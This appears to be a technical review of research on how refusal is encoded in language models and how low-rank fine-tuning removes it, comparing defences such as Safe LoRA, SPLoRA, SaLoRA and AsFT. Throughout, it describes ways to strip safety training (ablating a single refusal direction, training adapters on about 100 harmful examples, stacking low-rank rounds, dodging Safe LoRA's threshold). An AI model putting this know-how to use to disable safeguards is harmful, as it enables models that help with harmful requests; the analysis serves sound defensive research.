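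A rank-1 edit can break refusal even when a five-dimensional cone of directions controls it, because removing any single direction in the cone is enough. Suppose a model refuses only when two numbers in its state are both above zero, and a harmful request sets them to (3, 3). Removing the first direction gives (0, 3), removing the second gives (3, 0), and removing the mixture (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.48, −0.36). Each time, at least one number is no longer above zero, so the model complies. These directions all lie in a two-dimensional cone that controls refusal, and removing any one of them is a rank-1 edit. Removing a direction outside the cone, such as (0.6, −0.8), gives (3.36, 2.52), so the model still refuses.

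Two directions can be at right angles without being separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to Arditi's, then removed one of the two while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. The other direction became weaker in later layers, because each layer computes its output from the whole state. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence, in which removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer.

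They found several directions that passed this test, each independent of Arditi's and of the ones found before it, and each weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together kept raising the attack success rate, which was higher than with Arditi's single direction removed once four were removed. Removing several of Arditi's directions taken from different layers produced no similar increase. The independent directions thus seem to affect different parts of the refusal mechanism.

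This is reasonable evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, at least in that model, but weaker evidence about how many. The training targets for every new direction came from the model's behaviour with Arditi's direction removed or added, so the search may have kept finding variants of the same mechanism. The researchers list the shared targets as a limitation. An attacker who removed four independent directions would make a rank-4 change to each matrix and gain only a modest improvement over rank 1.

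Refusal directions can also differ by the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, a lack of ability, or a vague request. The directions were distinct, though the safety-related ones were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering models with any of them, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that a shared core of features determines whether the model refuses, while additional features shape how it words the refusal. This structure resembles the five detectors that feed one direction, though removing single directions left other components of refusal in place.

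### What extra safety training adds at each layer

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined what changes during safety training, whereas the studies of refusal directions start from a finished model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, once with supervised examples and once with DPO. The average StrongREJECT score on jailbreak attempts fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map that predicts the state after training from the state before it. They subtracted the identity map, which represents no change, and split the result into separate directions of change.

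They summarized the result with an effective rank. If the directions have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, the effective rank at a threshold τ is the smallest *k* for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau$$

For example, if the squared strengths are 80, 10, 6 and 4, the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80% and 3 at a threshold of 95%.

With supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold Pan and colleagues tried. It peaked around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. With DPO it kept rising toward the last layer, possibly because the DPO data contained more varied answers. Pan and colleagues interpret the rank of 1 in the early layers as a sign that safety training neither adds nor strengthens any directions there. The measure doesn't fully support this, because it depends only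 on the relative strengths of the directions, so a large change along one direction and a barely detectable one both have an effective rank of 1.

In later layers, the strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals that the training had added. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a role-play. When Pan and colleagues removed one such direction at layer 14, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others. So refusal depends on the strongest direction, and smaller directions influence whether a disguised request activates it.

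The experiment also suggests that Arditi's direction is a blend of several signals. Pan and colleagues compared their directions with one found by Arditi's approach. That direction predicted refusals well, even in early layers. Their individual directions were almost at right angles to it, yet the best predicted refusals nearly as well. A vector that averages several signals would produce this pattern.

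These ranks describe one further round of training on a model that already refused plain harmful requests. They don't include anything the model had learned earlier, such as recognizing toxic content. The training covered several types of jailbreak, and Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to grow with the variety of the data and the size of the model. That may be why the two studies that added refusals with LoRA disagreed about the best rank.

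### Repeated refusal openings and stable rank

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that refusal passes through so few directions because most refusals in the training data begin with the same few words.

In the last layer, the model scores every possible next word by comparing its state with a vector for that word. When the model is trained to begin its answer with a particular word, the gradient moves the last-layer state toward that word's vector and away from an average of the vectors for the words the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", training on any harmful prompt moves the state toward the same vector, so the changes for different prompts are nearly parallel.

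Labunets makes this precise with a table in which each row marks the first word of one training example. The stable rank of the table is one divided by the share of the most common opening. If all 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 8 openings appear ten times each, it is 8. If "I" opens half of them, it is 2, however varied the other half is. The theory predicts that part of this variety carries over to the gradients in earlier layers.

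The experiments used OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open model with 16 layers. For harmful prompts, the differences between its internal states and the average harmless state had a stable rank of roughly 1 to 3. Small training steps on refusals produced changes in the model's internal states with a similarly low stable rank, and the average change partly aligned with the refusal direction. In earlier released versions of the model, this direction was absent after pretraining and present after the first, supervised stage of post-training.

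Labunets then varied the openings in two ways. The first left the weights unchanged and selected groups of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals began with 1 to 16 different words. Groups with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction weakened refusals less in them. But the groups contain different prompts, which may also differ in other respects.

In the second, better-controlled experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank and made the refusals harder to remove with a single direction. The openings are the most likely cause because the questions were the same in every run, although the number of training steps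 also differed.

Developers could try varied openings with little effort, but Labunets doubts that they would be a complete defence. The study covered one small model and tested only attacks that remove a single direction. It didn't test harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, which could train new behaviour instead of deleting a direction. Labunets also cautions that stable rank measures how concentrated a set of linear changes is, not how strongly a direction influences behaviour. A layer with a low stable rank may therefore matter more for refusal than one with a high stable rank.

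### Removing more dimensions from a steering vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, seem at first to have tested dimensionality directly. They studied steering vectors, which developers add to a model's states to change its behaviour without further training. Vectors meant to alter traits such as self-awareness or power-seeking also made three chat models easier to jailbreak. To restore refusal of harmful requests while keeping the intended trait, Li and Kasneci trained a direction to remove from the steering vector.

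They also tried removing 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, using Qwen2.5 7B and the power-seeking vector. The table compares each version with the unsteered model. Attack success and false refusals are in percentage points, and trait strength is on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Dimensions removed from the vector | Change in attack success | Change in trait | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.9 | +1.10 | +0.2 |
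| 1 | −6.8 | +1.11 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −8.7 | +0.49 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6.8 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
| 8 | −6.0 | +0.95 | +0.4 |

Removing 4 or 8 dimensions did no better than removing 1. Removing 2 lowered attack success slightly more but lost over half of the steering effect.

This result can't show that the safety-related part of the model is one-dimensional, because the comparison involves a single steering vector *v*. Removing any set of dimensions from *v* means subtracting *v*'s projection onto them, which is one vector *p*. Removing only the direction of *p* gives exactly the same result:

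$$v - \frac{p\,p^{\top}}{\lVert p\rVert^{2}}\,v = v - p$$

The equation holds because *p*ᵀ*v* equals the squared length of *p*. A well-chosen one-dimensional removal can achieve anything an eight-dimensional removal can, so the differences in the table must come from how well the search during training worked, or from noise. Li and Kasneci present the pattern as consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues, who they say found that adding dimensions did not increase attack success. But Wollschläger and colleagues did report an increase in Gemma 2 2B, up to four dimensions.

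In the same study, removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors barely lowered the average attack success rate. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering raised the rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the refusal direction lowered it only to 33.6%, while removing the trained direction lowered it to 15.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the same two removals lowered it to 10.8% and 2.3%. Much of the damage therefore came from some part of the steering vectors outside the standard refusal direction, which is consistent with the view that more than one direction matters.

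### The objection to a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has dimensions of its own. They challenge defences that treat a few directions in the weights as a safety subspace and protect them. These defences usually find the subspace by subtracting a pretrained model's weights from those of its chat version and keeping the directions in which the two differ most.

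Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights on harmless mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful requests with compliant answers. They then measured the share of each weight change's squared size that lay in the supposed safety subspace. This share was about the same for harmless and harmful training, and no greater than in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If the subspace were specific to safety, one would expect the share to be larger for harmful training.

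The top directions had some effect on behaviour. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the weight change inside the subspace of top directions, the mathematics model solved more problems than with a random subspace, and the harmful model gave more harmful answers. The difference was sometimes small. In Llama 3.2 1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 was 3.66 for the top directions and about 3.55 for the random ones. They conclude that the model is sensitive to changes in these directions whatever it is learning.

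They also trained on data in which one fifth of the examples were harmful, then deleted the part of the weight change inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but the mathematics score fell too, and faster than when they deleted random directions. They compared harmful, safety and useful training by how much their main directions overlapped. Harmful and safety training never overlapped the most of any pair, and sometimes overlapped the least. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced internal states in overlapping regions.

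This is a strong objection to one way of finding a safety subspace, but a weaker one to the claim that a small edit can disable refusal. The smallest share of directions reported in the results is 1%, or about 40 directions in a matrix 4,096 wide, so a single refusal direction could be among them without standing out. Ponkshe and colleagues also ranked directions by how much safety or chat training had changed them, not by how much refusal depends on them. Wei and colleagues instead looked for directions active during refusals, and could remove some with little loss of general ability.

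A refusal direction can also exist when regions of internal states overlap. For example, two clouds of points on a sheet of paper can both spread in every direction, with one cloud shifted to the right. They extend along the same two dimensions, but the shift between their averages is still a useful direction. Arditi and colleagues build their refusal direction from this kind of shift, and Lee and colleagues' classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

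Even a perfectly distinct refusal direction might not be worth protecting, because fine-tuning can override it in a later layer, as it can when the critical weights are frozen.

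## Defences that limit what an adapter can change

If harmful fine-tuning removes refusals through a few directions, a developer could protect them by preventing adapters from changing those directions. Four methods from 2024 and 2025 try this. Their results also test the low-rank explanation, because restricting a few directions should help only if those directions matter.

### Safe LoRA step by step

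In *Safe LoRA* (2024), Hsu, Lin and colleagues correct an adapter after training, without any additional data. For each adapted matrix, they subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

For Llama 2, these are the chat version and the pretrained version. The columns of *V* are the output directions in which post-training changed the matrix. Hsu and colleagues then build a projection matrix,

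$$\hat{C} = V\,(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\,V^{\top}$$

which should keep the part of an update that lies along the columns of *V* and delete the rest. They train the adapter as usual and measure how similar its update Δ*W* is to the projected version:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat{C}\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\ \lVert \hat{C}\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

If *s* is below a threshold τ, the projected version replaces the update. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

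If a matrix has two output entries and post-training changed only the first, projection turns an update of (3, 4) into (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the update stays. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24 to its projection, (1, 0), so the projection replaces it.

The experiments used rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, 64 in total for Llama 2-Chat 7B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that this model didn't refuse, and a measure of usefulness. For the dialogue summaries, usefulness is the percentage overlap with reference summaries. In the other rows, it is GPT-4's rating of general chat answers on a scale of 1 to 10.

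| Fine-tuning data | Not refused: before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Usefulness: before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 | 34.0 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The second row is the most informative because the model was also learning a useful skill, summarizing. Hsu and colleagues projected only 7 of the 64 adapters, and the model kept nearly all of that new skill. When trained on the summaries without the harmful examples, the model failed to refuse 9.7% of requests, so Safe LoRA undid about as much damage as the harmful examples had caused.

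Other models were harder to protect. Llama 3 8B Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its adapters. Gemma, trained on the same mixture, still failed to refuse 32% of harmful requests after the correction, compared with 93% without it.

The refusal counts come from matching phrases on a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a compliant answer with a legal warning would count as a refusal. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because GPT-4's harmfulness ratings show the same pattern.

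Hsu and colleagues also fully fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on the 100 harmful examples. It then failed to refuse 95.5% of requests, compared with 95.8% after LoRA, and its average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 was 4.71, compared with 4.66. Rank-8 adapters on two matrices per block thus nearly matched full fine-tuning, at half the rank of the adapters that did so with Llama 3.1 and Mistral. But both methods scored so close to the maximum that a small advantage for either would not show.

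### What the projection removes

The exact formula has a mathematical problem. The inverse of *V*ᵀ*V* exists only if no column of *V* is a combination of the others. Llama 2 7B's query and value matrices are square, so whenever that inverse exists, *V* has an inverse too, and

$$\hat{C} = V\,V^{-1}\,(V^{\top})^{-1}\,V^{\top} = I$$

The exact projection would be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every update unchanged. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that their projection lowered harmfulness after the 100 harmful examples to 1.18, so the matrix they computed can't have been the identity. Rounding error is one possible cause, since inverting *V*ᵀ*V* numerically is unreliable when some directions in *V* are very weak.

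Their main results use a faster substitute, which takes about 0.009 seconds per matrix instead of 2.2:

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

*C* rescales directions instead of keeping or deleting them, so it is not a projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each output direction by σᵢ²/‖*V*‖, where σᵢ is the strength of *V* in that direction. For example, if *V* has 100 directions of strength 0.5 each, its overall size ‖*V*‖ is √(100 × 0.25) = 5, and every part of the update shrinks to 0.25/5, or 5%, of its former size. No multiplier can exceed the strength of *V*'s strongest direction, so *C* weakens the whole update if that strength is below 1.

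Safe LoRA may therefore work largely by deleting adapters. When Hsu and colleagues applied it to every adapter trained on the 100 harmful examples, the model returned to its original scores for both refusals and usefulness. Correcting the fully fine-tuned model also restored the original scores. Deleting nearly all of the training would produce the same results.

### Deleting adapters outright

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested deleting adapters in *Safe Pruning LoRA*. Their method, SPLoRA, also computes a projection from the aligned and unaligned weights, but uses it only to choose which adapters to delete. It ranks adapters by the Euclidean distance between each update and its projected version, then removes the ten with the largest distance. Unlike cosine similarity, this distance grows with the size of an update, so SPLoRA tends to remove the adapters that changed the model most.

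The tests used rank-8 adapters on all four attention matrices. After training on dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, Llama 2-Chat 7B failed to refuse 25.3% of harmful requests. Deleting ten adapters lowered this to 6.9%, and replacing the same adapters with their projected versions lowered it to 6.7%. The summaries were about equally good with either method. The directions that the projection preserves therefore seem to add little, and the main benefit comes from finding the right adapters to weaken.

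Deleting just five adapters brought the share down to 7.9%, and deleting 20 gave 8.6%. So the loss of refusals depended on a small part of the trained change. However, the adapters were trained together, and the remaining ones may not be able to suppress refusals without those that were deleted. If those matrices had been unavailable from the start, training might have removed refusals by changing others, as it did when researchers froze layers. Deleting the same number of adapters at random would show how much it matters which ones are deleted.

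### Blocking directions during training

*SaLoRA* restricts the adapter while it trains. The researchers ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model, recorded each adapted matrix's outputs, and found the 32 strongest output directions. They then multiplied the adapter's output by

$$C_S = I - U U^{\top}$$

where the columns of *U* are those directions. Whatever values the adapter learns, it can't write anything along them. The method also starts the adapter from values suited to the new task, because blocking directions makes training harder.

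After one pass through Alpaca, Llama Guard 3 labelled 23.7% of Llama 2-Chat 7B's answers to harmful AdvBench requests unsafe with ordinary rank-16 LoRA, and 3.5% with SaLoRA. The test requests and the prompts used to choose the directions came from the same repetitive set, which favours SaLoRA. But the unsafety score also fell from 37% to 5% or less on JailbreakBench, which was not used to choose the directions.

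Blocking 16 directions did almost as well as blocking 32. Sixteen is about 0.4% of the 4,096 output directions, so the adapter could still use almost all of them, and a general limit on how much the model can change wouldn't explain the result. This supports the low-rank picture better than Safe LoRA does. The adapter's unusual starting values may also have contributed. The test without them can't rule this out because it measured accuracy on the new task but not safety.

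The same experiments compared ordinary LoRA at ranks 16 and 32. Doubling the rank raised the unsafety score of Llama 2-Chat 7B from 23.7% to 31.7% but lowered it in the other three models, for example from 82.5% to 71.7% in Mistral 7B. These differences between single scores show no consistent effect of rank.

SaLoRA's experiments used only harmless training data, so they don't show whether the block would still work under harmful fine-tuning. The block's guarantee covers only the adapter's output, so the model's behaviour can still change. For example, an adapter in an earlier layer can change the input to a matrix, and the matrix's original weights may then produce less output along the protected directions.

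### Penalizing changes during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, also act during training, but they discourage changes instead of blocking them. They add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W\rVert^{2}$$

Here *C* projects onto the alignment direction, which is the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adapter can still learn changes outside that direction if they lower the task loss enough.

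AsFT reduced the average unsafety score of Llama 2-Chat 7B from 21.5% to 4.1% in tests with rank-8 adapters and news-classification data in which 0 to 20% of the examples were harmful. Safe LoRA reduced it to 6.8%. Accuracy was 83.8% with AsFT and 81.0% with Safe LoRA, which suggests that correcting an adapter gradually during training preserves more accuracy than changing it afterwards.

Yang and colleagues believe that harmful updates are dangerous because they are at right angles to the alignment direction. They measured a cosine of about 0.0006 between the two, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two unrelated changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, so 0.0006 is unremarkable and 0.0085 is surprisingly high for random directions.

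The penalty may also work for a simpler reason. If *C* keeps a single direction for each matrix, *I* − *C* covers every other possible change, and the penalty mostly limits the size of the update. That would explain why penalizing only changes along the alignment direction had no effect on harmfulness. Penalizing the size of the whole update equally in all directions would test this. (Yang and colleagues write *C* with Safe LoRA's exact formula. If they applied it to whole matrices of full rank, the penalty would be zero, so they must have computed something else.)

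In their undefended runs, Gemma 2 9B reached an unsafety score of 32% after rank-8 LoRA training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that it kept most of its refusals at rank 16. The two studies used different judges and data, but Gemma 2's resistance to adapters evidently has limits.

### Safe LoRA in other researchers' hands

The paper on each later method also reports results for Safe LoRA for comparison. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 2-Chat 7B answered unsafely or did not refuse, depending on the paper.

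| Test | Fine-tuning data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | Dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 25.3 | 8.6 | 6.9 (SPLoRA) |
| Ao and colleagues | Alpaca | 25.2 | 7.4 | 4.6 (SPLoRA) |
| *SaLoRA* | Alpaca | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 (SaLoRA) |
| Yang and colleagues | News classification, 100 harmful examples out of 1,000 | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 (AsFT) |

Safe LoRA helped in every test, though by very different amounts. Each newer method beat it, but those experiments were run by the newer method's developers, who had more reason to tune their own method than to tune Safe LoRA.

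SaLoRA and the other methods also make opposite assumptions about which changes are safe. Safe LoRA and AsFT favour updates along the directions in which alignment changed the weights, whereas SaLoRA forbids updates along the directions most active when the model refuses. If these were the same directions, one approach would preserve what the other removes. They may differ, since one set comes from weights and the other from outputs. But the contrast also fits the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that harmful updates lie no more in the supposed safety subspace than in a random one. If that is the explanation, some of these defences work by limiting change in general.

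### The cost on harmless tasks

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada tested Safe LoRA on four chat models, two from Llama 3 (1B and 8B) and two from Qwen 3 (4B and 8B), using five harmless datasets. They were not promoting a defence of their own. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science (ARC), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k) and yes/no reading comprehension (BoolQ). The fifth, Alpaca, has no comparable measure of accuracy.

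For every pair of model and dataset, they trained four adapters for five passes each, at ranks 16 and 64, on either the query and value matrices only or all linear layers. The published scores for these 80 adapters average or select across the four settings, which hides the effects of rank and target modules. They kept the learning rate fixed and set α equal to the rank, which makes the first Adam step about twice as large at rank 64 as at rank 16.

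They selected the most accurate version of each model for ordinary LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest versions for Safe LoRA. The table gives averages over the four models, in percent, calculated from their results. The unsafety scores come from Llama Guard 3 and averaged 12.1 for the original models.

| Task | Accuracy: LoRA | Accuracy: Safe LoRA, most accurate | Accuracy: Safe LoRA, safest | Unsafe: LoRA | Unsafe: Safe LoRA, most accurate | Unsafe: Safe LoRA, safest |
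|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.5 | 65.3 | 57.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Science10k | 70.6 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| ARC | 83.0 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 25.4 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| BoolQ | 89.9 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the most accurate versions, because choosing the safest Safe LoRA model by its test score makes the method look better than it is. Across 16 pairs of model and task, Safe LoRA clearly lowered the unsafety score in 10, raised it in 4 and barely changed it in 2. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 16 pairs.

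The results behind these averages differ greatly between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the safest version solved 49.7% of the maths problems, compared with 68.5% for ordinary LoRA. Qwen 3 4B became safer and more accurate at maths with Safe LoRA. On Science10k, Qwen 3 8B became less safe and less accurate.

Most of the average gain in safety comes from ARC, where Llama Guard 3 labelled many one-letter answers unsafe. When asked for help destroying evidence of a killing, a model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE", and the classifier labelled that unsafe too. Safe LoRA made many such answers coherent again, which is useful but isn't the same as restoring refusals. Without ARC, the average unsafety score falls only from 8.8% to 8.1%.

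Fine-tuning often did little damage for Safe LoRA to repair. Unsafety scores generally rose in the first two passes through the data and then fell, and both 8B models ended about as safe as they had begun. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how much Safe LoRA reduces performance on harmless tasks, but a weak test of how well it resists harmful examples. SaLoRA's developers call Safe LoRA unstable because its performance depends on its settings, and these results support that claim.

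### Fine-tuning services and open weights

Whoever runs the training has to apply Safe LoRA, SPLoRA, SaLoRA or AsFT. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can apply them to every customer's model and never release the uncorrected weights. But customers still choose the data, and Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find ways around it. An attacker might, for example, look for data whose updates stay above the similarity threshold.

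The service also has to know how strongly to intervene. With 10%, 30% and 50% harmful data, Hsu and colleagues corrected 7, 18 and 34 of the 64 adapters, and the model failed to refuse about 9 to 12% of requests each time. It's unclear whether a fixed threshold produced these adapter counts or the researchers chose them. A service can't choose the count by hand, because it doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful.

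Safe LoRA also needs an unaligned version of the model. The model's developer has one, but a company that fine-tunes the model may not. Hsu and colleagues found that a chat model whose refusals had been trained away worked nearly as well as the pretrained version. Yang and colleagues tried a variant of AsFT that uses harmful data to find the directions to avoid. The variant lowered the average unsafety score from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.2%.

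People who hold the weights can avoid these defences by training an ordinary adapter without the correction or by using full fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out more generally that developers can't control access to open weights or filter the model's inputs and outputs. A defence for this setting has to be part of the released weights and survive an attacker's training.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a defence that trains the model before release so that later harmful training makes little progress. Its developers report that it was the first method to withstand the attacks they tried. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini and others, examined the problem of testing such claims. A defence that withstands its developers' attacks may still fail under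 a different rank, learning rate or training length. In TamperBench, which searched over such settings, every hardened model failed under at least one attack.

### A guarantee up to a given rank

Lermen and colleagues suggested that developers might one day guarantee that a model resists adapters up to a certain rank. Under such a guarantee, a model given any adapter of rank *r* or less on a stated set of matrices would either still refuse most harmful requests or lose much of its ability. The guarantee has to allow for lost ability because an adapter can always turn a model's answers into gibberish, which contains no refusals.

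Tests can't rule out every adapter that could undo a model's safety training. A rank-8 adapter on Llama 2 7B's query and value matrices has 4.19 million adjustable parameters with no upper limit on their size, and a training run tries only a tiny fraction of their possible values. A developer would need a proof that covers all of them. A weaker guarantee would cover only the adapters that training can find within a certain budget. The defence by Rosati and colleagues is closer to this weaker kind, and they prove that an attacker can get around it by enlarging the model.

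For many chat models, the strong guarantee that no low-rank adapter can remove refusals fails even at rank 1. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals from Llama 2 7B, run without its system prompt, with a rank-1 change to each of 65 matrices. To offer the guarantee, a developer would first have to train refusals that no single direction controls, then show that no other low-rank change can remove them.

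Even a true guarantee would say nothing about rank *r* + 1, and raising the rank is cheap. Going from rank 8 to rank 16 on all attention and MLP matrices of Llama 2 7B adds only about 0.24 GB of memory. An attacker could also keep the rank low and train repeatedly. After merging one adapter into the weights, the attacker trains another on the result, and the combined change satisfies

$$\operatorname{rank}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2) \le 2r$$

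Eight rounds at rank 8 can therefore produce a change of rank 64. The original guarantee doesn't cover the later rounds, because each starts from a model the developer never tested.

Adding target modules has a similar effect. Rank-8 adapters on the 64 query and value matrices can use 512 directions in total, while rank-8 adapters on all 224 attention and MLP matrices can use 1,792. A guarantee for the smaller set does not extend to the larger one, even at the same rank.

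A guarantee against adapters below full rank does not cover full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of a 7B model needs about 80 GB of memory, which fits on a single large GPU. A 70B model would need at least eleven such GPUs, so a defence that ruled out all practical adapters would raise an attacker's costs considerably.

A rank-limited guarantee would be most useful to a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the rank and the target modules. If customers can fine-tune the same model repeatedly, the provider would also have to count the rounds, because each one can raise the rank of the total change by up to *r*. A guarantee at rank 8 would cover only the first round of rank-8 fine-tuning.
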